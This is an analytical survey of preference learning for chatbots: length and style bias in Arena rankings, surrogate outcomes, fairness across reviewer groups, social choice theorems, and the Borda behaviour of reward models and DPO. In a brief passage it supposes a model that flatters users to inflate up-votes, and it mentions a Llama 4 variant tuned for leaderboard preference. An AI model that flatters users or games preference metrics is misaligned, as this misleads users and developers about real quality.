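Here σ is the logistic function, a and b are the two models' scores, and z is the difference between the lengths of B's and A's answers divided by the sum of those lengths. The number γ measures how strongly length affects the choice, and developers estimate it along with the scores.

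Suppose two chatbots, A and B, answer the same 300 prompts. Their answers are equally long on 100 of them, and on the other 200 B's answers are three times as long as A's, so z is 0.5.

| Pairs | B wins | Logarithm of B's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of equal length | 40 | −0.41 |
| 200 in which B is three times as long | 120 | 0.41 |
| All 300 | 160 | 0.13 |

The ordinary model uses only the last row and puts B ahead by 0.13. In the first row z is zero, so b − a must be −0.41. In the second row, −0.41 + γ × 0.5 must equal 0.41, so γ is about 1.6. The length-controlled model therefore puts A ahead by 0.41 and predicts that B would win 40% of comparisons between equally long answers.

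LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports this regression on votes from Chatbot Arena, with three extra terms for headers, lists and bold text. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for formatting were between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after normalization, a response one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of otherwise even comparisons. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from the length of the answers that contain them.

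| Model, August 2024 | Rank without control | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small models dropped, Claude 3 Opus rose six places, and the leader stayed first. LMSYS also writes that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and on hard prompts it rose only from fourth to third.

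The correction is reliable only if longer answers don't differ in other ways. In the example, B may write more on the 200 prompts because they need an explanation, and people may prefer its answers there because the explanations are good. The regression would then remove real quality along with padding. LMSYS acknowledges this, noting that step-by-step reasoning could make an answer both longer and better. Having people compare short and long versions of the same answer would give better evidence.

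Style can also be what the user asked for. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena suggests this is probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Removing the effect of tone from those votes would penalize a chatbot for following the user's instructions.

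Developers have a reason to exploit such effects. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, dropped after Arena controlled for tone. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta had customized this version to optimize for human preference and should have made that clearer.

Style control has since spread. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports style-controlled scores, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also corrects for how long answers take to load. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) applied the idea to a benchmark with an AI judge. Correcting for length raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This shows that the AI judge had overvalued length compared with Arena's voters, but the corrected scores may still be biased towards long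 answers because the voters favoured them too.

Some of the bias is clearly a mistake, not a matter of taste. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. To keep such rating mistakes out of training, developers can fit a reward model with a length term, then leave the term out when they score the policy's answers.

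### Surrogates and limited reasoning

The other subject of that session is surrogates, which in medical statistics are early measurements that stand in for later outcomes, such as tumour size for survival. A chatbot's users vote on an answer straight away, but they may not know for a week whether it solved their problem.

Suppose a developer follows up a small sample of answers and finds that 80% of those with an up-vote solved the problem, compared with 30% of those with a down-vote. If 60% of all answers get an up-vote, the estimated success rate is 60% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%). A new version of the model flatters its users, and up-votes rise to 75%. The same calculation now gives 67.5%, even if flattery changed only the votes and the true rate is still 60%. Up-votes are a surrogate for success, and a surrogate is reliable only if the change to the model affects the outcome entirely through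 the surrogate. The developer therefore has to repeat the follow-up when the model changes.

The second session covers bounded rationality, the idea that people choose as well as their limited time and attention allow. Suppose raters compare a correct proof with a wrong one that sounds more confident. The 30% who check the steps pick the correct proof 95% of the time, while the rest judge by tone and pick it 20% of the time. The correct proof then wins only 42.5% of comparisons, so an ordinary reward model trained on them scores it lower.

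A developer who knows these proportions can recover the 95%. But 42.5% would also result if half the raters checked and picked the correct proof 65% of the time. The developer can't distinguish the two cases from choices alone and needs other data, such as how long each rater spent reading.

The session's title also mentions "computationally tractable choice", the name of a paper by guest lecturer Modibo Camara. He shows that people who can't solve very hard problems, but otherwise choose consistently, act as if they split a large decision into separate small ones. A rater who did this might judge each paragraph of an answer separately and miss a contradiction between two of them.

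### A peer-review assistant in four stages

People's circumstances differ, so a system that misreads behaviour misreads some people more than others. In *Whose?*, Truong, Haupt and Koyejo argue that developers favour some people at each of four stages: elicitation, learning, aggregation and decision. Their example is an AI assistant that learns from past reviews to help researchers review papers for a conference with 10,000 submissions and 5,000 reviewers.

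Developers decide whose reviews to study at the elicitation stage. They might favour people who write at least 500 words. In one of the textbook's exercises, 60% of both junior and senior reviewers are experts, but seniors have enough time in 90% of cases and juniors in 30%. With enough time, 90% of experts and 20% of non-experts write a long review. Without it, 30% of experts and 10% of non-experts do. If these rates apply to both groups, seniors write long reviews 58% of the time and juniors 34%, so the developers study seniors 1.7 times as often as juniors. They also misjudge the juniors, because 47% of juniors who write short reviews are experts, compared with 23% of seniors who do.

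In the next stage, learning, the developers choose a model of what reviewers prefer. A reviewer with a heavy load may avoid a long paper that she would otherwise enjoy. Stanford University recommends subtracting λ × n from the score of every paper, where n is the number of reviews she has already done. This doesn't work for comparisons because it lowers both papers' scores by the same amount, so it can only explain why she declines to review at all.

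A reviewer's load changes which paper she prefers only if it interacts with a feature of the paper, such as its length. Suppose she initially scores a 40-page paper 2 and a 10-page paper 1.5, and each review she completes lowers a paper's score by 0.01 points per page. She picks the longer paper 62% of the time before her first review and 27% of the time after her fifth. A model that ignores load fits her choices badly but works well for a colleague who reviews one paper a year.

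Aggregation matters if everyone shares one assistant. When developers train the reference policy on all past reviews, the most prolific reviewers influence it the most. If 30 seniors have written ten reviews each and 70 juniors three each, the seniors are 30% of the people but supply 59% of the reviews. The developers could weight each person equally, but the estimates would be noisier because some people have written very little.

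Finally, the developers decide whether the assistant should always follow a reviewer's preferences or sometimes override them. In another exercise, tone is scored from negative (harsh) to positive (constructive). The 30% of reviewers who are harsh prefer −0.8, the rest prefer 0.6, and the community standard is 0.3. Moving everyone halfway to the standard puts the harsh reviewers at −0.25, which reduces the harm to authors by 69% if harm is proportional to harshness. But it also makes the other reviewers less constructive, lowering them to 0.45. Moving only the harsh reviewers would protect authors equally well. This decision matters a lot to authors, but the assistant does not learn from them.

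### Does a 10% gap become 40%?

Truong, Haupt and Koyejo also argue that the four stages reinforce one another. Seniors get better help, use the assistant more and supply more data, which improves their help further. According to the chapter, a 10% sampling bias can become a 40% performance gap after one cycle. But elsewhere in the chapter, and in Stanford University's *Whose Preferences?* slides, a 10% advantage takes fifteen rounds to reach 40%.

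These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and they don't match the textbook's own formula. There, the ratio of seniors' quality to juniors' after T rounds is

1.1^(1.2^T)

This gives a gap of 12% after one round and 41% after seven. After fifteen rounds, the seniors' assistant is 4.3 times as good. An exercise with a more detailed model gives the opposite result. Both groups start with 100 queries, so the gap closes in the first round. In the second, the juniors are ahead, with a quality of 0.48 to the seniors' 0.44.

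Whether the gap grows depends on the exponent, which the textbook assumes to be 1.2. The exponent combines how strongly people's use responds to quality with how strongly quality responds to data. More data usually brings diminishing returns. If quality rises with the square root of the data and use is proportional to quality, the exponent is 0.5, and a 10% gap shrinks to 5% and then to 2%. For the gap to grow, use would have to more than quadruple when quality doubles. That could happen if people abandon a poor assistant altogether.

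Measured cases support the claim that design choices favour some people. The Facebook audit found the same pattern in India, where Hindu users saw posts by Muslim friends much lower in their Feed. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe research showing that clinicians are more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. A model trained to predict clinicians' judgements would learn to miss these problems too. But both cases were measured at a single point in time, so they don't show a gap growing from one round to the next.

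Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues studied something closer to the feedback loop in a 2018 paper that the textbook cites. They showed mathematically that training for average accuracy can widen the gap between groups when badly served users leave. In a test of text autocompletion with real users, a method that protects the worst-served group made minority users more satisfied. The loop is therefore plausible, but a team would have to measure how strong it is in their own system.

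### What equal representation costs

The textbook's main remedy at the elicitation stage is stratified sampling, which guarantees each group a minimum number of comparisons. The usual objection is that this makes the model less accurate for everyone else, and Stanford University acknowledges some loss of efficiency. The size of the loss depends on how heavily developers stratify the sample.

Suppose 90% of users belong to one group and 10% to another with different tastes, and the developers can collect at most 1,000 comparisons. The table gives each group's standard error for the estimated score gap between two options it likes equally.

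| Comparisons from the majority and minority | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.080 |
| 800 and 200 | 0.071 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

Doubling the minority's share slightly reduces the average error, because the hundred comparisons added for the minority lower it more than the hundred taken from the majority raise it. Collecting equal numbers from both groups raises the majority's error by a third. Moderate stratification can therefore be worthwhile for accuracy alone, and only stronger versions require a judgement about fairness. If the two groups have similar tastes, comparisons from each group also improve the estimates for the other, so stratification matters much less.

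The textbook also warns that choosing questions by Fisher information may neglect minorities. This is likely if the model cannot represent their tastes. If the model has separate scores for each group, the method tends to direct more questions to the group with less data.

Even five yes-or-no characteristics divide raters into 32 groups, many of them too small to measure well. Raters may also not want to disclose these characteristics to a data vendor.

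### Bias, noise and the rater's circumstances

The RLHF lectures and guides cover many of the same facts in different terms. Sharma and Yang present flattery and false authority mainly as flaws in the reward that a policy can exploit. Zhao's annotation class treats the preference for longer answers as a data quality problem. Lambert comes closest to the inversion problem with his example of a reluctant smoker, but he doesn't use it to show how to correct for the circumstances of a choice. Yang's slides on annotators cover whose choices developers collect more fully than Lambert's advice on vendors does.

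The choice of terms can affect how a team responds. If it treats length bias as noise, it may buy more comparisons, which only makes the biased estimate more precise. A team that considers the rater's circumstances will record who she was, how long she took and which answer she saw first. These details take little storage, and the team usually can't recover them later.

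## Impossibility theorems and whether they apply to RLHF

Better records can help developers learn what each rater wants, but raters disagree, so a chatbot that serves all of them needs a rule for combining their judgements. The best-known results in social choice theory prove that no such rule has every property people would like. Whether these results limit RLHF depends on their assumptions, which courses and guides often state only in part.

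### Three raters in a circle

Suppose three raters rank answers A, B, and C from best to worst. Rater 1 ranks them A, B, C, Rater 2 ranks them B, C, A, and Rater 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever answer the developers choose, a majority prefers one of the others. Nicolas de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785.

The majority preference here forms a cycle even though each rater is consistent. If three raters rank three answers at random, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles become more common with more raters and more answers, but even small departures from random rankings can make them much rarer.

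### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could always turn individual rankings into a sensible group ranking. He set five conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the group ranking covers every pair of answers and never goes round in a circle.
- Weak Pareto principle: if every rater prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
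- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each rater ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no rater whose preferences the group follows on every pair, whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more answers and two or more raters. Majority voting on each pair meets every condition except ordering.

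Condorcet's rankings also show why the conditions conflict. Call a set of raters decisive if, whenever they all prefer one answer to another, the group ranks that answer higher. By the Pareto principle, the set of all raters is decisive. Suppose we split a decisive set into two parts. Raters in the first part rank the answers A, B, C, those in the second rank them B, C, A, and any raters outside the set rank them C, A, B. Everyone in the decisive set prefers B to C, so the group ranks B above C.

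The group still has to place A. If it ranks A above C, it agrees with the ABC raters against everyone else, because only they prefer A to C. If it doesn't, A is no higher than C and therefore below B, so the group agrees with the BCA raters against everyone else, because only they prefer B to A. By independence, the group ranks that pair the same way whenever the raters split on it like this.

These raters can then decide other pairs too. Suppose the ABC raters won on A against C. If they now rank the answers A, C, B, while everyone else puts C first, the group ranks A above C because these raters decide that pair, and C above B because everyone does. It must therefore rank A above B. The others could have ranked A and B either way, so by independence their view of that pair makes no difference. Repeating the step covers every pair, which makes the smaller set decisive. Splitting that set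 repeatedly leaves a single rater, who is a dictator.

### Two conditions with one name

Arrow's independence condition is different from IIA in choice models, where the odds between two options stay the same when the set of options changes. In Arrow's condition, the set of answers is fixed, but raters' rankings of the other answers change.

A Bradley–Terry reward model can satisfy one and violate the other. Suppose 15 raters judge every pair among four answers.

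| Raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | C, B, A, D |
| 6 | B, A, D, C |
| 8 | A, B, C, D |

The Borda count gives an answer one point each time a rater prefers it to another answer. Here A gets 37 points and B gets 36. If the first rater changes her ranking to B, C, D, A, then B gets 37 and A gets 36. B has overtaken A although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better, so the Borda count violates Arrow's condition. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons puts the answers in the same order as the Borda count, so it violates the condition too, even though its scores satisfy IIA.

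### A rater who gains by lying

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved a related theorem in the 1970s about rules that pick a winner. If a rule accepts every combination of rankings, always picks exactly one winner, and allows at least three different answers to win, then either it has a dictator or some rater can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

The first of the 15 raters can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. Her true ranking is C, B, A, D, and if she reports it, A wins. If she reports B, C, D, A instead, B wins.

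She can benefit from this only if she knows roughly how the others will vote and cares which answer wins. Most paid raters see a few pairs for a model they may never use, so they probably have neither the knowledge nor the motive. Volunteers with a cause, or companies with a model on a public leaderboard, have more reason to try. Koyejo opened McGill University's *Bellairs Workshop on Social Choice and Learning* (2026) with a talk on manipulation in AI evaluation.

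### Two readers and one book

Amartya Sen's liberal paradox, from 1970, is about personal freedom. In the version in Stanford's textbook, two people called Prude and Lewd disagree about who should read a controversial book. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that Lewd reads it. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it.

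If each decides whether he himself reads the book, Lewd reading it beats nobody reading it, and nobody reading it beats Prude reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so every outcome loses to another. Sen proved that no rule can accept all combinations of preferences, avoid such cycles, respect unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each.

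The textbook calls these preferences nosy because each man cares about what the other reads. Nosy preferences are common in decisions about AI, and some are reasonable. Most people, for example, don't want a chatbot to explain bomb-making to anyone.

### What RLHF gives up

Arrow's theorem is about rankings that carry no information about strength of preference. RLHF produces numerical scores, but it infers them from noisy choices in which raters only judge one answer better than another. The scores therefore may not exempt RLHF from the theorem.

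Suppose every rater judges every pair consistently, and the reward model can give each answer any score. Training then accepts every combination of rankings, produces a complete ranking, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. By Arrow's theorem, it must violate independence, as it did with the 15 raters. So the theorem applies to this simple form of RLHF, but it doesn't make RLHF impossible.

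Developers can also deny other premises. The table lists the main options.

| Escape | Premise it denies | Theorems it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count and similar rules | The group's view of two answers depends only on raters' views of those two | Arrow |
| Median rule | Raters may have any rankings | Arrow, Gibbard–Satterthwaite |
| Comparable scores | Raters supply only rankings | Arrow |
| Random choice | The rule names one winner or one ranking | Arrow, Gibbard–Satterthwaite |
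| Personalization | Everyone shares one outcome | All three, if nobody minds what others get |

### Near-copies and the Borda count

Giving up independence makes the result depend on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose 60 raters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. The developers add a near-copy of B, which everyone ranks just below B. The 60 now rank the answers A, B, copy, and the 40 rank them B, copy, A. A gets 120 Borda points and B gets 140, so B wins.

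*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a serious weakness because a chatbot's answers to one prompt are often very similar. Stanford's textbook shows that the Borda count satisfies a weaker condition, under which the number of answers a rater places between A and B may also matter. That number roughly measures how strongly the rater prefers one to the other, but near-copies inflate it.

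### One dimension and the median

Raters' preferences are single-peaked if the answers lie along a line and each rater likes an answer less the further it is from her favourite. For example, suppose five raters want answers of 50, 100, 150, 300 and 600 words. The median is 150, and a majority prefers it to any other length. The rater who wants 600 can't raise the median by asking for 6,000, and asking for fewer than 150 would only lower it.

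Developers can steer the result by adding fixed votes of their own, which economists call phantom voters. Adding two phantom voters at 50 words lowers the median to 100 words, and raters still have no reason to lie.

The median rule requires answers that differ along a single line. Condorcet's three rankings don't fit on such a line, because no rater would rank the middle answer last, yet A, B and C are each ranked last by one rater. Cycles can return once raters care about both length and tone. The median rule doesn't resolve Sen's paradox either, which arises even when the options are ordered with Prude reading the book in the middle, making both readers' preferences single-peaked.

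Conitzer and colleagues use the median to combine ratings. One rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, and two others give it 6. If the developers take the average, the first rater can pull it from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. The median stays at 6 whatever she reports. Conitzer and colleagues note that this protection assumes she only wants the final rating to be close to her own.

If each answer's score is its median rating, a rater can't move that score closer to her honest rating by exaggerating. But in RLHF she may care more about which answer wins. Suppose three raters give answer X ratings of 6, 4 and 8, and answer Y ratings of 5, 7 and 7. Y wins with a median of 7 to X's 6. The first rater prefers X, and if she rates it 10 instead, its median rises to 8 and X wins.

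### Comparing strengths of preference

Another response to Arrow, collecting scores instead of rankings, isn't enough by itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Sen proved that the impossibility remains if each person has a numerical scale but nobody can compare one person's scale with another's. Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless.

Fitting one reward model to many people's choices means comparing how strong their preferences are, without any argument for doing so. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the noise in people's choices is the same size for everyone. Suppose half the raters prefer A and half prefer B equally strongly, but B's supporters are in more of a hurry, so that A's supporters pick A 88% of the time and B's supporters pick B only 73% of the time. A then wins 57.5% of the comparisons and gets the higher score only because its supporters chose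 more carefully.

Developers could instead ask for ratings and rescale each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1. Someone content with cheap food and someone who enjoys only caviar would then count as equally well off when each gets their favourite. The encyclopedia questions whether that is fair, since satisfying the caviar lover costs far more.

### Drawing lots

Language models already choose their words partly at random, so a developer could aim for a fair mixture of answers. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, because any one answer leaves something out. The simplest lottery over answers picks a rater at random and uses her favourite. No rater gains by lying, because her report matters only if she is picked.

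The lottery is bad at finding compromises. Garg, in *Networks and Markets*, a Cornell Tech course, gives an example in which 45 voters rank three options A, B, C, 40 rank them C, B, A, and 15 rank them B, A, C. B beats A 55 to 45 and beats C 60 to 40, and nobody ranks it last, but the lottery chooses it only 15% of the time. If one rater in a hundred preferred a dangerous answer, the lottery would also give that answer to one user in a hundred.

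Unlike this kind of lottery, ordinary RLHF doesn't necessarily give a minority its share, because how often it gives each answer depends on the reference policy and β as well as the votes. Conitzer and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the system lists a few representative answers together.

### A chatbot for each user

Personalization removes the need for a shared ranking because, with only one person to satisfy, there are no preferences to aggregate across people. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, aashishreddy distinguishes direct alignment, which serves an AI system's owner or operator, from social alignment, which serves society as a whole.

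Conitzer and colleagues list several drawbacks of building separate systems. Separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and some institutions, such as a national government, need one system for everybody. Systems with different goals may also come into conflict. Sen's paradox returns if people have nosy preferences, which are preferences about what other people's systems do. If my chatbot refuses to help with a bomb, that doesn't protect me from a neighbour whose chatbot agrees. Developers therefore need some limits that apply to all users, and setting those limits again requires aggregating people's preferences.

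### Why the theorems still matter

Researchers who think the theorems matter for AI accept that these ways around them exist, but argue that developers have to choose one and that the choice affects the result. Conitzer and colleagues show this in an example with 23 voters.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

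The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which breaks a cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, picks B. A team that pools its comparisons and trains a reward model has also adopted a rule for combining preferences, usually without discussing the alternatives.

Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers train a model to predict how each kind of rater would score an answer. In a separate step, developers would combine the predictions for a representative population using a rule that they state openly. However, the predictions may be poor for people who seldom supply comparisons.

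The argument for stating the rule is convincing, but the theorems provide less support for claims about how much harm a given rule does. They prove only that a failure can happen, and a team would need data on real raters to know how often it does. Researchers have begun to study the training methods themselves. The Bellairs workshop included talks on enforcing axioms in rules that minimize a loss and on whether preference optimization serves people's preferences. In 2026, the newsletter of ACM SIGecom, a research group on economics and computation, published a 30-page article on alignment and social choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) sets out a research agenda that joins machine learning, economics and social choice theory.

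### Community Notes

The textbook's main example of a working system is Community Notes, the note-rating system on X. The equation of its factor model is

rating of note j by rater i = μ + α_i + β_j + p_i × q_j + noise

Here μ is the average rating, α_i is the rater's generosity, β_j is the note's quality, p_i is the rater's political position and q_j is the note's slant. The system infers each rater's position from how they rated other notes. It publishes a note if β_j is above a threshold. The textbook prints the rater's term as α_j, with the note's index, which would make it impossible to separate a generous rater from a good note.

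Garg compares a note that gets 62 helpful ratings from one group and 5 from another with a note that gets 32 from each. The first note has more helpful ratings in total, 67 to 64, but he says a system that rewards agreement across groups could still rank the second note higher.

Under the textbook's equation, which note ranks higher depends on how many people rated the notes. If the groups have positions of +1 and −1, the quality term ranks notes by the average of the two groups' approval rates. With 100 raters in each group, the one-sided note ranks higher, averaging 33.5% to the balanced note's 32%. With 200 raters in the first group and 100 in the second, the balanced note ranks higher, averaging 24% to the one-sided note's 18%.

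The equation removes the advantage of belonging to the larger group, but strong support from one group can still make up for weak support from the other. A stricter rule would rank notes by their approval in whichever group likes them less, and it would choose the balanced note in both cases.

The textbook's case study concentrates on the method's advantages, but the method also has drawbacks. When one group is twice as large, each rating from the smaller group counts twice as much. The system may also hide notes that are correct but divisive. An accurate note that 90% of one side and 10% of the other find helpful does no better than a note that half of each side likes. A determined rater could also vote like an opponent on unimportant notes, so that her later ratings look like support from the other side.

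Garg's lecture distinguishes combining tastes from combining evidence about a fact. Giving experts more weight makes sense for facts but is usually undesirable for tastes. Community Notes partly does both with a single score, β_j. A high β_j shows that people who usually disagree found a note helpful, but the note could still be false.

### Teaching the theorems

Stanford's CS329H has two sessions on aggregation in autumn 2026, and only one is about the theorems. The textbook chapter is too long to cover in that time, since its own teaching plan requires four 50-minute lectures and a discussion section, with 20 minutes for the two theorems and 10 for their implications for RLHF.

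The chapter's summary gives only three of Arrow's conditions: unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship. Majority voting meets all three. The theorem also needs two more conditions, which the chapter includes in its definition of a rule, so a student who revises from the summary will miss the condition that the median rule does not meet. Stanford's concluding chapter calls the theorems "fundamental limits" on any aggregation mechanism, although the aggregation chapter teaches several ways around them.

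Garg's spring 2026 lecture is a better introduction for someone who has never studied voting. He states both theorems informally and without proof, then compares several rules on the same set of votes. His version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is slightly too broad, because it requires only that different winners are possible. A rule that always chooses between the same two options by majority vote fits his description, but nobody can manipulate it. In a final paragraph on AI, he asks whether a simple majority is the right way to combine data labels or the verdicts of language models used as judges.

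Other courses go further into AI. In his Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026) teaches "virtual democracy", which collects data, learns preferences and aggregates them in separate steps. His example is a system that recommends which organization should receive each food donation. Northwestern University's *Preference Aggregation for AI Alignment* is a whole graduate course, in which students present and extend recent papers.

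Lambert's book covers the subject in its chapter on preferences. According to Manning's summary of that chapter, no single method of aggregation can satisfy all fairness criteria at once, and workarounds such as comparing people's utilities can conflict with keeping an AI system open to correction. Practitioners can't tell from this summary which condition their own training breaks. Conitzer's paper, which Lambert co-wrote, is the better source for that question. A team that pools comparisons can act on the paper's warning about near-copies by removing them from the pool before asking anyone to judge.

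## What a reward model computes when raters disagree

Developers who pool comparisons from people with different tastes usually fit one Bradley–Terry reward model to all the comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that such a model ranks answers by their Borda scores. Siththaranjan et al. call the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects her judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input. Her mood and her reading of the instructions are hidden context too.

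### Why the scores follow win rates

Each comparison corrects an answer's score by the observed result minus the predicted probability. Training stops when the corrections to each score cancel out, at which point each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

Suppose that developers have unlimited comparisons, can give every answer any score, and draw both answers in a pair independently from the same distribution D. Write P(y beats z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z, r for the fitted scores and σ for the logistic function. At the optimum, for every answer y,

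Σ D(z) × P(y beats z) = Σ D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z))

The sums run over all answers z, and an answer compared with itself counts as half a win. The left-hand side is the Borda score of y, expressed as its average win rate against a randomly drawn answer. The right-hand side is the model's prediction of that rate. This prediction depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

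This short proof is from Halpern, Micha and colleagues' *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), which traces the equation back to Zermelo. Zermelo and several later authors assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true, but the proof doesn't need that assumption. It does need finite scores, and an answer that wins every comparison doesn't have one. Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with this by adding a small penalty on large scores, and the Borda order still holds.

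### The majority's favourite and the compromise

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The earlier example used these rankings with C as a near-copy of B, but C can be any answer that everyone likes less than B. If raters compare each pair equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
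|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the wrong win rate for all three pairs, and for A against B it predicts the wrong winner. Its average win rates are still exact, with A winning 60% of its comparisons in both columns, B 70% and C 20%. Optimizing a policy can turn a small gap in scores into a large difference in behaviour. If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy gives B about 95% of the time and A about 5%.

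A has a good claim to be the right answer because 60% of raters rank it first, and it therefore beats each rival by 60% to 40%. Most raters could reasonably feel overruled if the chatbot gave B. The case for B is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank A last. The Borda count favours broadly accepted answers, which is attractive for a chatbot that has to serve everyone.

The rankings can't determine whether A or B has the higher average rating, because they don't record how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Suppose the majority rates A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the minority rates them at 0, 1 and 0.5. B's average is then 0.94 and A's is 0.60. If the majority's ratings are instead 1, 0.1 and 0 and the minority's are 0.8, 1 and 0.9, A's average is 0.92 and B's is 0.46. Both cases produce the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally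 that no method can always recover the order of average ratings from such data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10, mentioning it raises the average by 1.2 points but loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers also point out the opposite danger, that a system which gives full weight to strong feelings may serve the people with the most extreme views.

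A common complaint about the Borda count is that it rewards bland answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three equally common types of reader. One type scores a long summary 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another scores them 0, 1 and 4, and the last scores them 0, 1 and 0. The medium summary has the lowest average score (1, against 1.33 for the other two) but the highest Borda score.

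The medium summary, however, beats each of the others only 50.3% of the time. With β at 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO produces the medium summary 36% of the time and the others 32% each. A policy trained on the true averages would produce the medium one only 2% of the time. The main harm here is that DPO hardly changes the policy, because strong opposing preferences almost cancel out.

Some teams avoid the Borda count unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers have several raters judge each pair and keep only the majority's verdict, treating the other votes as noise. The fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority. In the example, discarding the minority votes changes the winner to A.

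### Checking the textbook's theorem

Stanford's textbook deserves credit for presenting the Borda result for DPO, since students can otherwise learn DPO without hearing that it works like a voting rule. But the theorem as printed is too strong. It states that DPO multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor proportional to the answer's Borda score.

The A-B-C example is a counterexample because DPO's factors are not proportional to the Borda scores. The Borda scores of B, A and C are in the ratio 3.5 to 3 to 1. At β = 1, DPO multiplies their probabilities by factors in the ratio 4.7 to 3.5 to 1. At β = 0.1, B's factor is 21 times A's, although its Borda score is only a sixth higher. The textbook's proof ends with the condition that predicted and observed win rates match, which implies the same order but not the same proportions. Shirali and colleagues correctly state the result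 as a match in order only.

The textbook's version of that condition also has misprints. The average on the left-hand side should be over the distribution the comparisons come from, and the formula should compare each answer's probability with its reference probability.

A box headed "When DPO Does Not Find the Borda Winner" also wrongly states that the result needs a correctly specified Bradley–Terry model. If one set of scores explained everyone's choices, the Borda order would be the order of those scores, and there would be no disagreement to resolve. The result is useful because it holds when the model is wrong. However, the box correctly notes that the outcome depends on who judges the pairs and how developers sample them.

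### How sampling picks the winner

In the A-B-C example, the developers can change which answer wins by changing how often they draw C, even if every rater's preferences stay the same. The table shows the fitted scores for different shares of C, with A and B equally common.

| C's share of the draws | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.81 | 0 |
| 33% | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |
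| 20% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.49 | 1.29 | 0 |

B gains from comparisons with C because it always wins them, while A wins only 60% of the time. A ranks first once C's share falls below 20%. Developers often draw answers from the model they are training, so the choice between A and B may depend on how often that model produces C.

Smaller changes can be enough when the top answers are close. Shirali and colleagues give a case with two types of user and three answers in which raising one answer's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More data doesn't help, since their calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons.

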